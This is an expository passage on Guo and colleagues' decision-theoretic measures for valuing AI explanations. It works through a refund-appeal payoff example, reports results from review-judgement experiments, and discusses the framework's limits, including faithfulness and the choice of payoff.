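Guo and colleagues propose to value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher first has to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, and the payoff from each action under each set of facts. There are then three quantities to calculate:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that any reader could gain from the information in the case. It is the average payoff of an ideal reader who uses that information perfectly, minus the payoff of the best single action for all cases.
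- The *human-complementary value* is the part of the possible gain that people don't already achieve. It is the ideal reader's payoff with the full information, minus the ideal reader's payoff with only people's unaided decisions to go on.
- The *behavioural value* is the average payoff of real people who get the explanation, minus that of people who don't.

The refund customer has to decide whether to appeal. Suppose 30 percent of refusals are wrong, an appeal against a wrong refusal always recovers the 80 euros, and any appeal takes time the customer values at 5 euros. An appeal is then worth 75 euros if the refusal was wrong and −5 euros if it was right.

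| Customers | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Never appeal | 0 euros |
| Always appeal | 0.3 × 75 − 0.7 × 5 = 19 euros |
| Appeal only against wrong refusals | 0.3 × 75 = 22.50 euros |
| Original explanation: 20% appeal, whether or not the refusal was wrong | 0.2 × 19 = 3.80 euros |
| Fuller explanation: 60% appeal against wrong refusals and 10% against right ones | 0.3 × 0.6 × 75 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 = 13.15 euros |

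If the case file shows which refusals are wrong, the theoretic value is 22.50 − 19, or 3.50 euros. The behavioural value of replacing the original explanation with the fuller one is 13.15 − 3.80, or 9.35 euros. Real customers can gain more than the theoretic value because they start below the 19 euros that an ideal reader would get by always appealing. Guo and colleagues treat such a result as a sign of poor task design, since people could improve just by learning how common each outcome is. In the refund case, the shop could tell customers that three refusals in ten are wrong, and those who then always appealed would gain more on average than they do with the fuller explanation.

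The researchers applied their measures to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, so explanations could still help a lot. Highlighting the words that had influenced an AI model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to what people could already work out, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and 1 percentage points. Testing people without explanations first could save researchers from running a study that is unlikely to find a benefit.

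In the hotel experiment, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful. To find out how much an explanation's content contributes, researchers have to compare the explanation with a meaningless one, as this experiment did, and not just with no explanation.

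Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the case and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation helps real readers only because they overlook or misuse information. This is true of an employee who has the complete file, but a customer who has never read the policy learns something new from an explanation that mentions the exemption. Researchers can still apply the measures to the customer by counting only the information the customer has, but the theorem then no longer applies.

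The approach also assumes that someone can establish the right answer for every test case, which is difficult when the outcomes of many refusals are unknown. Some of the demonstrations used substitutes for people. The biopsy example used a set of rules applied to radiology reports in place of physicians' decisions, and a test of whether explanations help auditors find a flaw in a model's training used a language model as the auditor.

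The choice of payoff matters most. If the shop counts only its own money, every appeal against a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 80 euros, and the most valuable explanation is the one that deters the most appeals. Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of payoffs when the right one is uncertain. That helps when people disagree about the size of a loss, but someone still has to decide whose losses to include. An auditor may want a faithful explanation of a refusal that nobody can now change, but that explanation would have no value under a measure based on the customer's decision to appeal.
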